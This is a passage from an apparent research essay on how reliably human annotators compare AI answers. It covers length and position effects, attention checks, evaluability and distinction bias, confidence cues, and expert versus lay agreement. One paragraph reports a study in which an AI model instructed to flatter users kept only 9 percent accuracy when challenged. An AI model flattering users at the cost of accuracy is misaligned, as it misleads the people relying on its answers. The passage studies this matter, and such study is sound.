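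Preferring a longer answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because people differ in how much detail they want. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, using an AI judge to score each answer's accuracy. Voters valued accuracy more than any other feature, but they differed in how much they liked length and tables. A paid annotator who picks the longer answer for a stranger may be imposing their own taste or guessing at the stranger's.

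Other data show almost no overall preference for length. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Strong preferences in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, but the small difference suggests that annotators don't generally just pick the longer response.

Position had little overall effect in any of the three large sets of votes. PreferRead annotators showed no significant preference for the first or second response, the first model won 49.9 percent of the decisive Compar:IA votes, and Arena voters chose the left answer 34 percent of the time and the right 35 percent, with the rest calling a tie or rejecting both. This is evidence against the simplest form of satisficing, in which people accept the first decent answer they read. If many people did this, and most read the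 first answer first, that answer should win more often. But habits that favor opposite positions could cancel out, as with the second-response margin in HelpSteer2.

### Careless, or undecided?

When people disagreed in PreferRead, they read about 7 percent more slowly than when they agreed, looped more often and covered almost exactly as much of the text. If careless clicking caused most of the disagreement, they should have read faster and covered less. They seem more likely to have been trying to choose and finding it difficult.

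Carelessness would also have to be very common to explain an alpha of 0.25. If a share c of judgements are random clicks and careful annotators always agree, alpha is roughly (1 - c)², the probability that two annotators are both careful. An alpha of 0.25 would then mean that half of all judgements were random. But annotators covered less than 10 percent of the words in only 1.9 percent of trials, and some of those were probably accidental clicks, since the software didn't let people go back. Someone can read much more than 10 percent and still choose thoughtlessly, but it is hard to believe that half of all judgements were made that way.

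The eye-tracking study also suggests that better attention alone doesn't produce agreement. Its readers matched the original labels only 58 percent of the time, even though they sat in a laboratory, could avoid unfamiliar subjects, and judged pairs that the researchers had picked because the original rankings put the two responses far apart.

Annotators who disagreed may have had firm but different tastes, so their disagreement doesn't prove that they had no view. Careless annotators can also agree, for example when two people skim and both pick the answer with more headings. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* describes a similar problem in questionnaires, where quick, good-enough answers can make responses look more consistent than they should.

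### What attention checks catch

Researchers try to catch careless annotators by setting a minimum time, adding questions that anyone who had read the text could answer, or including a pair in which one answer is obviously worse. These checks are good at finding people who click without reading. de Langis and colleagues suggest asking about the later part of each response, which would discourage people from stopping halfway. Such questions might also make people read more thoroughly than usual, which would help researchers who want better labels but mislead those studying how annotators normally work.

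Passing an attention check with a planted pair shows only that an annotator can spot a large difference. The students in Wang and colleagues' study would have passed such a check, yet they often disagreed about which of two real research proposals was better. Attention checks also don't catch an annotator who reads all of answer B and believes the fourteen-day deadline because of B's confident wording.

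Signs of hesitation may help to identify undecided annotators. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, studied six trained annotators who were paid by the day, so they had no financial reason to rush. Agreement on the best of five summaries was still only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.59. It was 0.46 on a new interface, where annotators also had the harder task of ranking several summaries. The new interface recorded how often annotators changed their top choice, and this was significantly related to whether they agreed with each other. A developer could use these changes, or looping, to decide which pairs need more votes. In PreferRead, however, looping was too weakly related to agreement to justify discarding individual judgements.

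### When is it reasonable to stop early?

An annotator can reasonably stop reading a text once nothing in the rest of it could change their choice. If answer B had begun by explaining how to repaint a flat, the annotator could have rejected it without reading further. Choosing a text usually requires more reading than rejecting one, because a text can open well and still have a serious error at the end. Skipping more of the rejected text, as people did in PreferRead, is therefore reasonable if they rejected it for something they had read and not because they were tired of reading.

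If A had no comparable fault, the housing lawyer could stop reading on finding that B gave a deadline when the country was unknown. A layperson who stops at the same point because B seems thorough takes a bigger risk, especially if they haven't finished A. A researcher could measure that risk by moving the deadline from B's last paragraph to its first for half of the annotators. If fewer people chose B when the deadline came first, some of the annotators given the other version had probably stopped before reaching it.

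## How does unfamiliarity with a subject change a comparison?

An annotator can read both tenancy answers in full and still not know whether the landlord had fourteen days to return the deposit. They might ignore the deadline, guess whether it is right, or go by something they can judge, such as how sure answer B sounds. These approaches can lead to different choices, and some are easier to repeat than others.

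### Two second-hand dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, calls an attribute hard to evaluate if people can't tell how good a particular value is without something to compare it with. Most people would rather have more entries in a dictionary, but don't know whether 10,000 is a lot. A torn cover is easier to evaluate because they know it is bad without a comparison.

Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each. The others saw only one. Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)* gives the average prices:

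| How students saw the dictionaries | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | $24 | $20 |
| Both side by side | $19 | $27 |

Students who saw only one dictionary had little besides its condition to judge it by. Those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, and the cover then mattered less. The $4 gap between the two groups who saw one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the two rows is too large for that. Different students saw the dictionaries alone and together, so no individual contradicted themselves, unlike the students who chose one bet and priced the other higher.

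An annotator who saw only answer A would have a similar problem. Its four sentences might be all the tenant needs or might leave out half the law, and a layperson can't tell which. With B next to it, they can at least see that B mentions a deadline and A doesn't. If A had given a deadline of thirty days, they would see that the answers conflict. This is a good reason to show two texts together when the judge doesn't know the field.

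However, the students already knew that more entries were better. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) state the theory's assumption that people know which direction is preferable, even if they can't judge a single value. That often isn't true of factual claims. Stating a deadline makes B better if the deadline is right and worse if it is wrong, and nothing in A shows which it is. The comparison draws attention to the deadline without making it easier to check, so readers may credit B for an extra fact that is false.

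### How much background does a judge need?

Whether an attribute is hard to evaluate depends on what the judge knows. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's academic potential from 0 to 10, based on a score in an exam they had never heard of. Each student saw one score. Among those who knew only that higher was better, the average rating was 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When the researchers also told students that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3.

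Other students learnt only that the average score was 1,250. They rated 1,100 and 1,200 about equally low, and 1,300 and 1,400 about equally high. They could tell whether a score was good or bad, but not how good or bad it was.

Hsee had found earlier that a similar hint could remove a reversal like the one with the dictionaries. In that experiment, 202 students priced two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. The measure of sound quality was a distortion percentage, and everyone knew that lower was better. Half also learnt that most players fell between 0.002 and 0.012 percent. Hsee and colleagues report the average prices:

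| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | 0.003% distortion, 5 discs | 0.01% distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | One alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | One alone | $222 | $177 |

One sentence about the range was enough to make students value the player with better sound more highly, even when they saw it alone. An annotator might get similar help from a note that deposit deadlines vary by country. They still wouldn't know whether fourteen days was right, but they would have a reason to distrust an answer given without asking where the flat was. However, a note on deposits won't help with a pair about antibiotics, so each pair needs its own note, written by someone who knows which facts matter.

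### Differences that only show side by side

The annotator sees two answers, but the tenant will receive only one. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that comparing options can mislead people, because they overestimate how much a difference will matter to someone who sees only one option.

In their first experiment, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems and rated how happy they would be from 1 to 9. Some compared four possible sales figures, while others saw just one:

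| Copies sold | Happiness when comparing all four | Happiness when seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the sales figures expected 240 sales to make them much happier than 80. Students who saw only one figure were almost as happy with 80 as with 240, and their ratings for 80, 160 and 240 sales did not differ significantly. Both groups recognised that selling nothing was much worse.

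Hsee and Zhang then replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book. Students gave nearly the same ratings whether they compared grades or saw only one, presumably because they already knew how good each grade was. Comparison therefore exaggerates differences mainly on attributes that people don't know how to judge, which are also the ones where they most need a comparison.

In another experiment, 55 students in China decided whether other students would recall a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate or recall a success while eating a 5-gram one. They were told to make the others as happy as possible, and they knew that the others wouldn't hear about the alternative. Even so, 65 percent chose the failure and the larger chocolate. On a scale from -4 to 4, students who received that combination rated their experience at -0.71 on average, compared with 2.41 for those who recalled a success.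 The size of the chocolate didn't significantly affect how much they enjoyed it.

In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues later repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. They reproduced the result for book sales, but a catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, records the overall outcome as mixed.

If the bias applies to text, an annotator may choose B because it has six headings and A has none, although the tenant would have been happy with A's layout. But a difference can matter even to readers who don't notice it. The owner of the smaller dictionary may be satisfied until they look up a word that isn't there, and the tenant may be delighted with B until the landlord's lawyer points out a problem with it. The annotator has to judge whether a difference would affect the reader later, which is hard without knowing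 the subject. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that experiments on these reversals do not settle whether either way of evaluating options is reliable.

### Does practice make preferences steadier?

An annotator who compares fifty pairs of answers about tenancy may develop firmer views about them. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied this process using unpleasant electronic noises, which nobody had prior experience of choosing between. The noises varied in loudness and length, and the worse ones generally earned more points, which counted towards participants' pay.

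The 84 participants began in one of four ways. Some only read descriptions of noises, while others read the descriptions and heard the noises. The rest chose between noises and heard the one they picked. Their choice was either easy, with one option clearly better, or hard, with a trade-off. Everyone then made 45 choices between pairs of new noises, heard the chosen noise each time, and finally rated all ten noises. The researchers counted how often a choice contradicted these ratings.

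The group that had heard noises at the start contradicted its ratings in 35 percent of the first nine choices and 21 percent of the last nine. It chose faster than the group that had only read descriptions, but over all 45 choices it didn't contradict its ratings significantly less often. Familiarity may have helped early on, before the other group had heard enough noises to catch up.

Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices produce steadier preferences than easy ones, because people have to work out which trade-offs they are willing to make. The evidence is weak, since the total number of contradictions didn't differ significantly between people who started with hard choices and people who started with easy ones. The difference in confidence was clearer, as people who started with easy choices felt surer of their later preferences. An annotator could likewise become confident on a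 run of obvious pairs and stay confident on difficult ones, which is a reason to be careful with the confidence ratings that some projects collect.

In another of their experiments, participants' choices had no consequences they could learn from. Thirty-nine students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. In the first half of the choices, students passed over an oven they later rated higher 60 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent if they had chosen at random. In the second half, the figure fell to 49 percent, so practice seems to have helped.

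Some of this improvement may have come from timing. Students gave the ratings last, so their later choices were closer in time to the ratings. If their preferences had simply drifted throughout the session, the later choices would also have matched the ratings better. Asking for ratings both before and after the choices would help to separate drift from growing stability.

*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

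Experience can also make annotators more consistent without making them more accurate. After judging fifty pairs, an annotator may have learnt to prefer answers that state a deadline. They will then apply this rule more consistently than someone judging their first pair, even if some of the deadlines are wrong.

### Judging confidence instead of accuracy

When people can't answer a hard question, they often answer an easier one without noticing. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. An annotator who can't tell whether B's legal claim is true can still tell whether it is fluent, detailed and confident.

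*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared generated answers that differed in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgements of errors. Their overall preferences gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The models used are now several generations old, but a modern model can still be confidently wrong about a country's tenancy law.

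In a much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) varied signs of confidence separately from accuracy. They showed 5,151 people a chatbot's correct or incorrect response to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The response came either with no indicator or with one such as a confidence label, a percentage or information about sources. Confidence and source indicators had a small effect on people's first impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learnt whether the response was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the indicator.

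This suggests that confidence influences people who don't yet know the answer, but not by much. Annotators rarely get feedback, so their first impression is usually the only one that counts. The effect could also be larger in a pairwise comparison. Warren and colleagues gave each person one version, and a confidence rating can be hard to evaluate alone. In their interviews, some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. Side by side, 85 percent is clearly better than 30 percent under either interpretation. Most of the indicators were also labels added to the response, which readers may treat differently from a confident writing style.

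Trusting a confident answer can be reasonable. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people perceived accurate answers as 9.5 points more confident than hallucinated (made-up) ones. If accurate answers do sound more confident, someone with no other information should take tone into account. But people may have perceived some accurate answers as more confident because they recognised them as true. The gap was also small compared with the 46 points separating both kinds of answer from refusals.

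Confidence is only one aspect of tone. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to make one AI model put accuracy first, flatter the user to varying degrees, or behave as usual. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 82 percent of the time, the usual version 60 percent and the most flattering version 9 percent. Yet human users of the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than users of any other version found theirs.

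This shows that a version can do far better on accuracy without earning more approval from people who have little chance to see the difference. It doesn't show that people prefer inaccurate answers. The instructions changed tone and accuracy together, and the participants were discussing policy opinions or getting feedback on emails, so they may never have encountered the factual errors that the tests found.

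### Guessing and following the wrong cue

People who don't know the subject may choose at random, or they may consistently follow a cue that has little to do with accuracy. Of the two, only random choice lowers test-retest agreement.

Suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs, each with one correct answer, and knows enough to identify it in 40. In the other 60, they might toss a coin or pick the more confident answer:

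| Choice in the other 60 pairs | Correct choices, out of 100 | Same choice on a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 70 on average | 70% |
| More confident answer, correct in 45 of the 60 | 85 | 100% |
| More confident answer, correct in 30 of the 60 | 70 | 100% |
| More confident answer, correct in 20 of the 60 | 60 | 100% |

The retest detects guessing, but every annotator who follows confidence gets a perfect consistency score, whether that cue helps or misleads them. A project that kept only its most consistent annotators would choose the misled annotator in the last row over the one who tosses a coin, and its labels would get worse.

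A researcher has to change the texts to tell these annotators apart. The researcher could name the tenant's country in the question and write four versions of answer B, in which the deadline is either right or wrong for that country and is stated either firmly or with some doubt. Each annotator would compare one version with answer A. If B won more often when the wording was firm, but no more often when the deadline was right, annotators would be relying on tone. If neither change made a difference, they might be guessing or choosing B for its headings. Showing them the same pair again would help to separate those two explanations.

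## Do experts compare texts more reliably than lay readers?

A developer who doubts that annotators can check a fourteen-day deadline could pay housing lawyers to compare the tenancy answers instead. Lawyers are expensive, so it matters how much better their judgements would be. In several studies, experts agreed with each other much more than lay readers did. But three psychiatrists who used the same rubric barely agreed with each other. When people seeking emotional support rated the replies they received, lay judges often matched those ratings more closely than experts did.

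### Early evidence for experts

In *All That's "Human" Is Not Gold*, Clark and colleagues (2021) asked untrained people whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The participants did no better than chance, and brief training raised accuracy to 55 percent at most. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska and colleagues (2021) compared crowd workers with English teachers. Only the teachers' ratings distinguished human stories from those of GPT-2, an older model. The crowd workers did better when they saw human and AI text together, which fits the research on evaluability.

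In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in translations with the whole document in view. The translators clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, and they ranked the machine systems very differently than crowd workers did.

These results were a good reason to hire experts. But good judges were easier to identify in 2021, because human writing was usually better than machine writing and a competent reader could be expected to prefer it, which is no longer a safe assumption.

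### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, and 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and several AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Readers compared a human excerpt with an AI one without knowing which was which. In one task, they chose the better-written excerpt. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to the author's style.

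The researchers tested two kinds of AI writing. For the first, three models from 2024 received the same instructions and 20 sample passages as the human writers. For the second, they fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on an author's complete works. Three trained writers judged each pair, along with 19 general readers for the first kind and 21 for the second.

| Question | AI model | Readers | Odds ratio | Chose AI | Kappa |
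|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Prompted | Trained writers | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Better written | Prompted | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Better written | Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Better written | Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Closer in style | Prompted | Trained writers | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Closer in style | Prompted | General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
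| Closer in style | Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Closer in style | Fine-tuned | General readers | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI excerpt. These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were, because they divide the odds of the AI excerpt winning by the odds of the human excerpt winning. One wins whenever the other loses, so if p is the share of choices that went to the AI:

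odds ratio = (p/(1 - p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI 74 percent of the time, not eight times in nine. The formula reproduces the reported shares for the fine-tuned model, and the other shares in the table come from the same formula. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained writers' initial preference for human text as six- to eight-fold, but the writers chose human excerpts about two and a half to three times as often as AI ones.

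Even so, trained writers preferred human prose to that of the prompted models, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's prose. In every condition, the trained writers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. Their agreement on quality rose after fine-tuning, but their agreement on style fell slightly.

If the researchers calculated kappa from whether each reader chose the human or the AI excerpt, two trained writers agreed on which was better written roughly 77 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 84 percent after. For two general readers, the figures were about 55 and 63 percent.

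### What the trained writers had in common

The trained writers who judged the excerpts were the same 28 people who had written the human ones. They never judged their own work, but they had studied in similar programmes and may have learnt to admire the same things. Their preference for human prose in the first condition was partly a preference for prose by people like themselves. A group of romance editors or newspaper critics might have agreed with one another just as often but preferred different excerpts.

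The trained writers may also have been recognising AI writing. Before fine-tuning, detection software identified 97 percent of the AI excerpts, and the higher an excerpt's detection score, the less the trained writers liked it. General readers' preferences were much less related to the score. Clichés are a reason to dislike the prose itself, and their density accounted for about 16 percent of the link between detection scores and the trained writers' choices. Writers who marked an excerpt down because they spotted a familiar AI habit may instead have been judging where it came from.

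Recognition probably doesn't explain all of the writers' agreement. The software flagged only 3 percent of the fine-tuned excerpts, yet the writers' kappa for quality went up. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned condition covered only 30 of the original 50 authors and used one AI excerpt per author, each of which appeared in three pairs.

Differences in effort could explain some of the gap between the groups. The trained writers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers required written explanations and excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison, but that minimum time was low. Someone who took 31 seconds would have to read more than 1,700 words a minute to finish two 450-word excerpts.

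### Does low agreement mean that lay readers were guessing?

General readers can't all have been choosing at random. After the model was fine-tuned, they chose the AI excerpt as better written 70 percent of the time, far more often than chance would allow with so many judgements. A kappa of 0.12 is consistent with this, because a group can have a strong overall preference and still have a kappa of zero.

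This would happen if every general reader had a 70 percent chance of choosing the AI in each pair, because all their agreement would count as chance agreement in kappa. It would also happen if 70 percent of readers always preferred the AI's style and the rest always preferred the human's. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so their data can't distinguish readers whose choices vary from readers with firm but different tastes.

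The low kappa shows that general readers' choices depended little on which pair they were reading. A value of 0.12 implies that the AI's share of their votes on a given pair was typically about 16 points above or below its 70 percent average. For trained writers, the typical difference was about 40 points around an average of 58 percent. They largely agreed with one another, strongly favouring the AI in some pairs and the human in others. A developer who wants to know which of two particular excerpts is better would learn more from one trained writer than from one general reader, provided that the writer's standards are the ones that matter.

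In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons people gave for their preferences, apparently using the same trained writers' judgements and those of 131 lay judges. Lay judges often praised an excerpt for flowing well or being easy to follow. Trained writers said more about the narrator's voice, characters' motives and specific images. Two trained writers sometimes singled out the same image or fault, such as explaining too much.

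One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Long sentences are a good reason to enjoy an excerpt less, but it would be a mistake to treat them as a sign that it sounds less like Wallace. Explanations like this suggest that lay readers had their own criteria, although the choice blindness experiments showed that a sensible reason may not be what decided the choice.

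### Can reader profiles explain the disagreement?

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to infer readers' tastes from their judgements. They combined five datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of topics and changes in mood. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher, and recorded how much the model relied on each feature. They sorted the readers into two clusters without using information about their backgrounds.

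Most of the lay readers fell into one cluster and most of the experts into the other, with literature students split between the two. The models for the mainly lay cluster relied more on readability and sentence structure, while those for the mainly expert cluster relied more on themes, rhythm and mood. Marco and colleagues conclude that conflicting results about AI fiction largely reflect real differences in what readers value.

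This would fit Chakrabarty and colleagues' results well, but their datasets differed in both readers and stories. Business students read film synopses of about 80 words and preferred the AI's 58 percent of the time. Critics and professional writers compared AI stories with fiction from the *New Yorker* and preferred the AI's only 2 percent of the time. The clusters may reflect differences in the readers, the stories, or both. The expert datasets also had only 13 readers.

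One of the features also looks wrong. Marco and colleagues report that lay readers care about the variety of a story's vocabulary, which they define as the number of words divided by a count of text segments. This ratio can't be negative, yet the average for the human-written film synopses is -646.

The profiles also can't show whether two lay readers want the same thing, because the models record how much a feature matters to a reader but not whether the reader likes it. Two readers who both care about sentence length could be placed in the same cluster even if one likes long sentences and the other dislikes them, and they would disagree about almost every pair. A stronger test would give both groups the same stories and check whether a model of each reader's taste predicts that reader's later choices better than a model of another reader's taste does.

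### Experts on ordinary chatbot answers

Literary style is an unusual case because trained writers have spent years discussing it. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at more typical chatbot requests, using the MultiPref dataset, in which Zhang and colleagues found widespread disagreement. Two crowd workers and two experts compared each pair, and the dataset's creators had screened the experts for knowledge of the subject.

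The two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of pairs, including cases where one called a tie. Jha took the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2 percent of them.

Inconsistency within individuals could produce a reversal this clear even if experts and crowd workers had the same standards. Suppose both experts and both crowd workers lean towards the same answer and each picks it 80 percent of the time, as the three-day retest might suggest. Ignoring ties, each pair would agree 68 percent of the time, so both pairs would agree in about 46 percent of cases. The two pairs would agree on opposite answers in about 5 percent of all cases, or 11 percent of those in which both pairs agreed. That 11 percent is slightly more than Jha found.

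Jha also compared two groups that both had some claim to expertise, the creators of the MT-Bench benchmark and the experts they recruited. In the 246 cases where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time. The comparison between experts and crowd workers used different questions and models, so the two reversal rates aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that the gap between experts and crowd workers was unusual.

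Experts and crowd workers also ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, perhaps because there were few models and they differed fairly widely in quality. Jha estimates that changing the group of annotators would alter a ranking of ten models 86 percent of the time. Overall, these data don't show that paying for experts would make much difference on everyday chatbot answers, but they also don't show whose judgements were correct.

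### Emotional support and mental health

Some professions teach explicit standards for judging a text. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues asked three experts and a larger group of crowd workers to rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The raters used 21 questions from four rating schemes, such as how far the helper had validated the person's emotions.

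The median weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One group of crowd workers with an hour of training still did not reach the experts' level of agreement.

Crowd workers sometimes saw support in replies that the experts considered dismissive. In one conversation, a helper answered a complaint with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's problem as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but three others labelled it as validating, encouraging or understanding. In one set of conversations, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48 percent of the replies that the experts' median rating identified as dismissive. The experts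 never disagreed with one another in this way.

The experts agreed most about things they could observe directly, such as whether the helper had asked questions or given practical advice, and less about whether the helper had shown understanding. So part of their advantage was that they could apply clear definitions consistently.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from about 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and on one factor they disagreed more than chance would predict. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage.

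In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging their scores would produce a compromise that reflected none of their views. With only three psychiatrists, however, it is hard to tell whether these differences reflect schools of thought or individual habits.

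Some of the disagreement might also disappear in a pairwise comparison. The psychiatrists' ratings differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A strict psychiatrist and a lenient one can score responses very differently but still prefer the same one. But they would choose differently if one wanted the AI to send a suicidal user straight to a crisis line and the other wanted it to keep the user talking.

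### Criteria that experts can't fully explain

If experts disagree because they use different criteria, a developer could ask them to write those criteria down. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this helps. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size, and later filled in a questionnaire about their backgrounds and how they assigned scores.

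The researchers then adjusted a small AI model to imitate each expert. When they added the expert's stated criteria to information about the expert's background, the model matched fewer of the expert's scores in seven of nine cases, more in one, and the same number in one. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of what guides an expert's score is hard to put into words, or that the experts' later explanations didn't describe how they had scored.

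This is indirect evidence, because the test measured a model's accuracy, not how well the experts understood themselves. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, and it may have made poor use of the extra text. The changes were also small. The reported percentages fit test sets of roughly 40 to 150 scores per expert. If those were the sizes, six of the seven declines were one to three scores each, and the seventh was eight.

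The model's overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how predictable the experts were. The model matched their innovativeness scores only 4 percent of the time, while random guessing would match them 10 percent of the time even on a ten-point scale. This suggests that the model consistently scored too high or too low.

Lin and colleagues also asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5 percent of scores stayed the same, while 25 percent fell by a point and 37.5 percent rose by a point. The researchers don't say how many scores they compared, but it could be as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of 12.5.

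Chakrabarty and Dhillon found more direct signs that experts can be unsure of their own criteria. They told 21 of the trained writers which excerpts were by AI, then interviewed them. One writer admitted to looking mainly for readability, and worried about having chosen easier excerpts over more original ones. Others said they no longer trusted their ability to recognise good writing.

The interviews probably inflated these doubts, because the researchers had sent each writer 15 examples in which someone preferred an AI excerpt, ten of them over the writer's own work. A writer could also feel differently about an excerpt after learning that no person wrote it, without any change in taste. But if the first writer's account is accurate, even someone with years of training can judge by the quality that lay readers mention most.

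### Agreeing and being right

Experts who agree with each other more often are more reliable, but they can still be wrong. Many of the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study switched to the weaker document when the researchers made it longer, even though they knew their field. Experts with the same training may also have learnt the same mistake.

In the emotional support study, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received on nine of the questions. Most of these questions asked how a reply would make the recipient feel, so the recipient's own rating is the obvious standard. On six of the nine, the crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Although the experts agreed with each other, their ratings often didn't match how the recipient felt.

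Kumar and colleagues offer another explanation, that recipients and crowd workers may both rate generously out of politeness. If both groups rate everything highly, their ratings will match fairly well even if neither group can tell a good reply from a bad one. Comparing how each group ranked the replies would help test this, because general generosity doesn't affect the order.

On other questions, such as whether answer B's deadline is right, a lawyer is a better judge than the tenant who received the answer.

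### Knowledge and shared standards

Training can give experts knowledge, a shared standard for using it, or both. The psychiatrists had knowledge and a common rubric but disagreed about what a good response should do. Lv and colleagues' 16 report judges agreed partly because they had practised until their labels matched the researchers'.

Knowing that annotators are experts tells us little about their reliability unless we also know what they were asked to judge. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all PhD students with training in political science, labelled texts from 14 published studies using written rules based on each study. Their agreement was high when they identified negative campaigning (alpha = 0.87) but no better than chance when they identified emotive language (alpha = -0.02).

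The researchers then rewrote the rules for identifying discussion of an adversary's domestic politics, a task on which they had agreed poorly. The new rules had clearer definitions and explained what to do in mixed cases. The researchers' agreement, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of this improvement may have come from memory and discussion, because they had already seen the texts and had written the new rules themselves. The study's crowd workers received the same rules but agreed with the researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other.

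The researchers also asked subject specialists to label some of the texts on climate security and fiscal policy. They found no systematic sign that they disagreed with the specialists more than with one another. Good rules may therefore let a careful non-specialist do some of a specialist's work, at least when deciding whether a text fits a definition. Choosing the better of two texts is less constrained, because people can follow the same definitions and still weigh a text's strengths differently.

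In the tenancy example, annotators could follow a rule to reject any answer that states a legal deadline when the country is unknown. A layperson could apply this rule to answer B as easily as a lawyer. But if B had named the country and given the wrong deadline, the annotator would need to know the law or look it up to catch the error. Three housing lawyers would probably all notice it. They might still disagree about whether the tenant should go to a dispute service or settle for half the money, and knowing more law wouldn't necessarily help them agree.

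## How well can an outsider judge a text meant for someone else?

A housing lawyer can say whether the deadline in an answer to a tenant is right, but not whether that tenant would rather settle for half the money than spend months in a dispute. Most annotators are outsiders in this sense. How well they judge for someone else depends on what they don't know and on which question they think they are answering.

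### Three questions in one instruction

An annotator told to "choose the better answer" could choose the one they like, the one the person who asked would prefer, or the one that is better by some standard, such as legal accuracy. Suppose the annotator in the tenancy example hates headings and would personally choose the short answer, A. They guess that a worried tenant would prefer B, because it is sympathetic and says the landlord has lost the right to the money. But B states a legal rule without knowing the country, and if the project's standard rules that out, the annotator would choose A.

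The second question is also ambiguous about time. The tenant may prefer B when they first read it but, a month later, after the landlord's solicitor has replied, prefer A.

Annotators can look unreliable when they are consistently answering different questions. Suppose there are three possible questions, a third of annotators answer each one, and everyone answering the same question makes the same choice. If two of the questions lead to A and the third leads to B, two annotators chosen at random agree only 56 percent of the time, even though every annotator would make the same choice next week.

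### What is the annotator there to do?

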